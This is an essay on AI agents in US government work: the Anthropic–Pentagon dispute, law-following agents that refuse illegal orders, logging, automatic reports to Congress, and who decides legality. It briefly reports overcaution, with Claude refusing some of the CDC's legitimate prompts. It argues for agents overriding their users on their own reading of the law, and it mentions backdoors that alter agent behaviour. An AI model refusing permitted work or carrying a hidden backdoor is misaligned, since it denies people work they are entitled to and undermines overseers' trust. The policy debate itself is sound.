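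On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

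Whoever wins, a supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for refusal by officials. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, much as Nixon could turn to Bork when other officials refused. Hegseth's objection also has some force on non-domination grounds. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, so a supplier that could veto government decisions would hold uncontrolled power of its own.

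### When refusal does harm or never comes

Officials who resist orders are sometimes defying the law, as Southern officials did when they refused to desegregate schools. In 1957, President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to escort nine Black students into a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the students got in because the soldiers obeyed him.

Supporters of presidential control can also appeal to democracy. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. On that reasoning, a system that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would greatly strengthen democratic accountability. Rozenshtein regards this as the absurd but logical end point of the unitary executive theory, and suggests that friction inside the bureaucracy may help protect the country from tyranny. Voters also elect the Congress whose laws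 the president must carry out, and few of them have approved the views that the system would attribute to the president on specific issues such as wetlands.

One objection to relying on human refusal is that people often obey terrible orders. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his men to kill the Jewish women, children and elderly people of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer at once. In a far less extreme case, Robodebt ran for years despite the government lawyers' warning. An AI agent that reliably refused to take part in a massacre would be a better safeguard than most of the men in that battalion were.

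AI agents may also leave better evidence than officials, who can act on a nod, because an agent needs an instruction that a log can preserve. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could make funding for a presidential model conditional on keeping its prompts, outputs and logs, though a president might claim executive privilege over them. Nixon's secret tapes did much to end his presidency, but only after the Supreme Court ordered him to hand them over. Logs expose abuse only if someone outside the president's control can read them and the president's staff cannot edit them.

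### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

A government could use AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders instead of relying on people to refuse them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors propose that agents in important government roles should obey core parts of the law even when their users tell them not to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would decline an order to freeze the bank accounts of everyone who attended a protest.

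Rozenshtein lists this among the more ambitious remedies, but points out that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. A model can also refuse too much. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access better suited to the agency's work.

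Identical agents also lack the useful disagreement found in a human workforce. If a thousand officials receive a doubtful order, some will carry it out and others will object, and the objections may reach a court. A thousand copies of one agent will mostly reach the same answer, so either the order goes through unopposed or the whole operation stops because of one model's reading of a statute. Agencies could restore some disagreement by using models from several developers.

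An agent's ability to refuse illegal orders must also be hard to remove. A president who dislikes a law-following agent could replace it with a more obedient one, and the developer could not prevent this if the model's weights are public. Congress could pass a bill denying funds to agents that fail a test of lawfulness, but the president could veto it, and inspectors would need a way to find backdoors that make an agent behave differently under certain conditions.

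### Reports, court orders and better-equipped citizens

The Lawfare agenda asks whether government agents could report abuses to Congress automatically, send committees real-time updates or comply with subpoenas without waiting for an official. This would replace some of the disclosures that whistleblowers make today. It could also overwhelm the committees. If agents took 10 million actions a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, Congress would receive 100 false alarms daily, some containing military secrets. The agenda's more modest idea is a separate AI auditor that checks the agents without revealing sensitive information. Neither idea helps if the majority in Congress supports the president and ignores what it learns.

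Complying with court orders is a narrower task than complying with the law as a whole, because a judge has already decided what the government must do. An agent could check for such orders before acting and stop when one applies, but it would still need to interpret them. In the Anthropic dispute, an agent handling the Pentagon's purchases would have had to work out that one designation was no longer in effect while another, under a different statute, still was. The agent must also act slowly enough for a judge to intervene. A legislature could require a delay of a few days before agents take actions that are hard to reverse, such as deporting someone, with exceptions for real emergencies.

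Citizens and courts could use AI as well. Few of Robodebt's wrong decisions reached the tribunal, and a tool that read a claimant's bank records, spotted the averaging and drafted an appeal could have greatly raised that number. If one in ten of the 794,000 debts had gone to the tribunal, it would have needed help to handle about 79,000 cases. Another question in the agenda is whether people should be able to sue the federal government for damages when it uses AI to violate their rights. To sue, they would have to know who harmed them, so the law would need to make government agents identify themselves, at least in records that a court can open.

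### Who decides what is unlawful

Some orders are easy to classify. No legal theory lets a president have a rival murdered, and an agent should refuse without consulting anybody. The harder orders are like the one at issue between Parnell and Amodei, where surveillance may be lawful, or may only look lawful until a court examines it. Someone has to settle what the agent does in the meantime:

| Who decides | Advantage | Main risk |
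|---|---|---|
| The president's lawyers | They can answer quickly and know the secret facts | They work for the person giving the order |
| The developer | It does not answer to the president | Nobody elected it, and it can lose the contract |
| The AI agent | It can check every order | Every copy can make the same mistake |
| A court | It is independent and normally gives public reasons | It may take months |

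By default, the president's lawyers would decide which orders the system treats as lawful. The executive branch already treats opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, and the Lawfare agenda lists their growing use to shield doubtful actions among its concerns. If an agent accepts those opinions as the law, a president can get it to carry out an order it has refused by obtaining a memo that says the order is legal.

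A better arrangement would sort decisions by how clear the law is and how much harm an error could do. AI agents would refuse to do what a statute or court has plainly forbidden, regardless of any memo to the contrary. They would carry out ordinary orders of disputed legality but record them for later review, as most officials do now. They would wait for a judge when an order is both legally doubtful and hard to undo. Freezing protesters' bank accounts can wait two days for a ruling, but a cyberattack on the power grid must be blocked sooner, so Congress would have to authorise that kind of response in advance and prevent a president from using the same authority against protesters.
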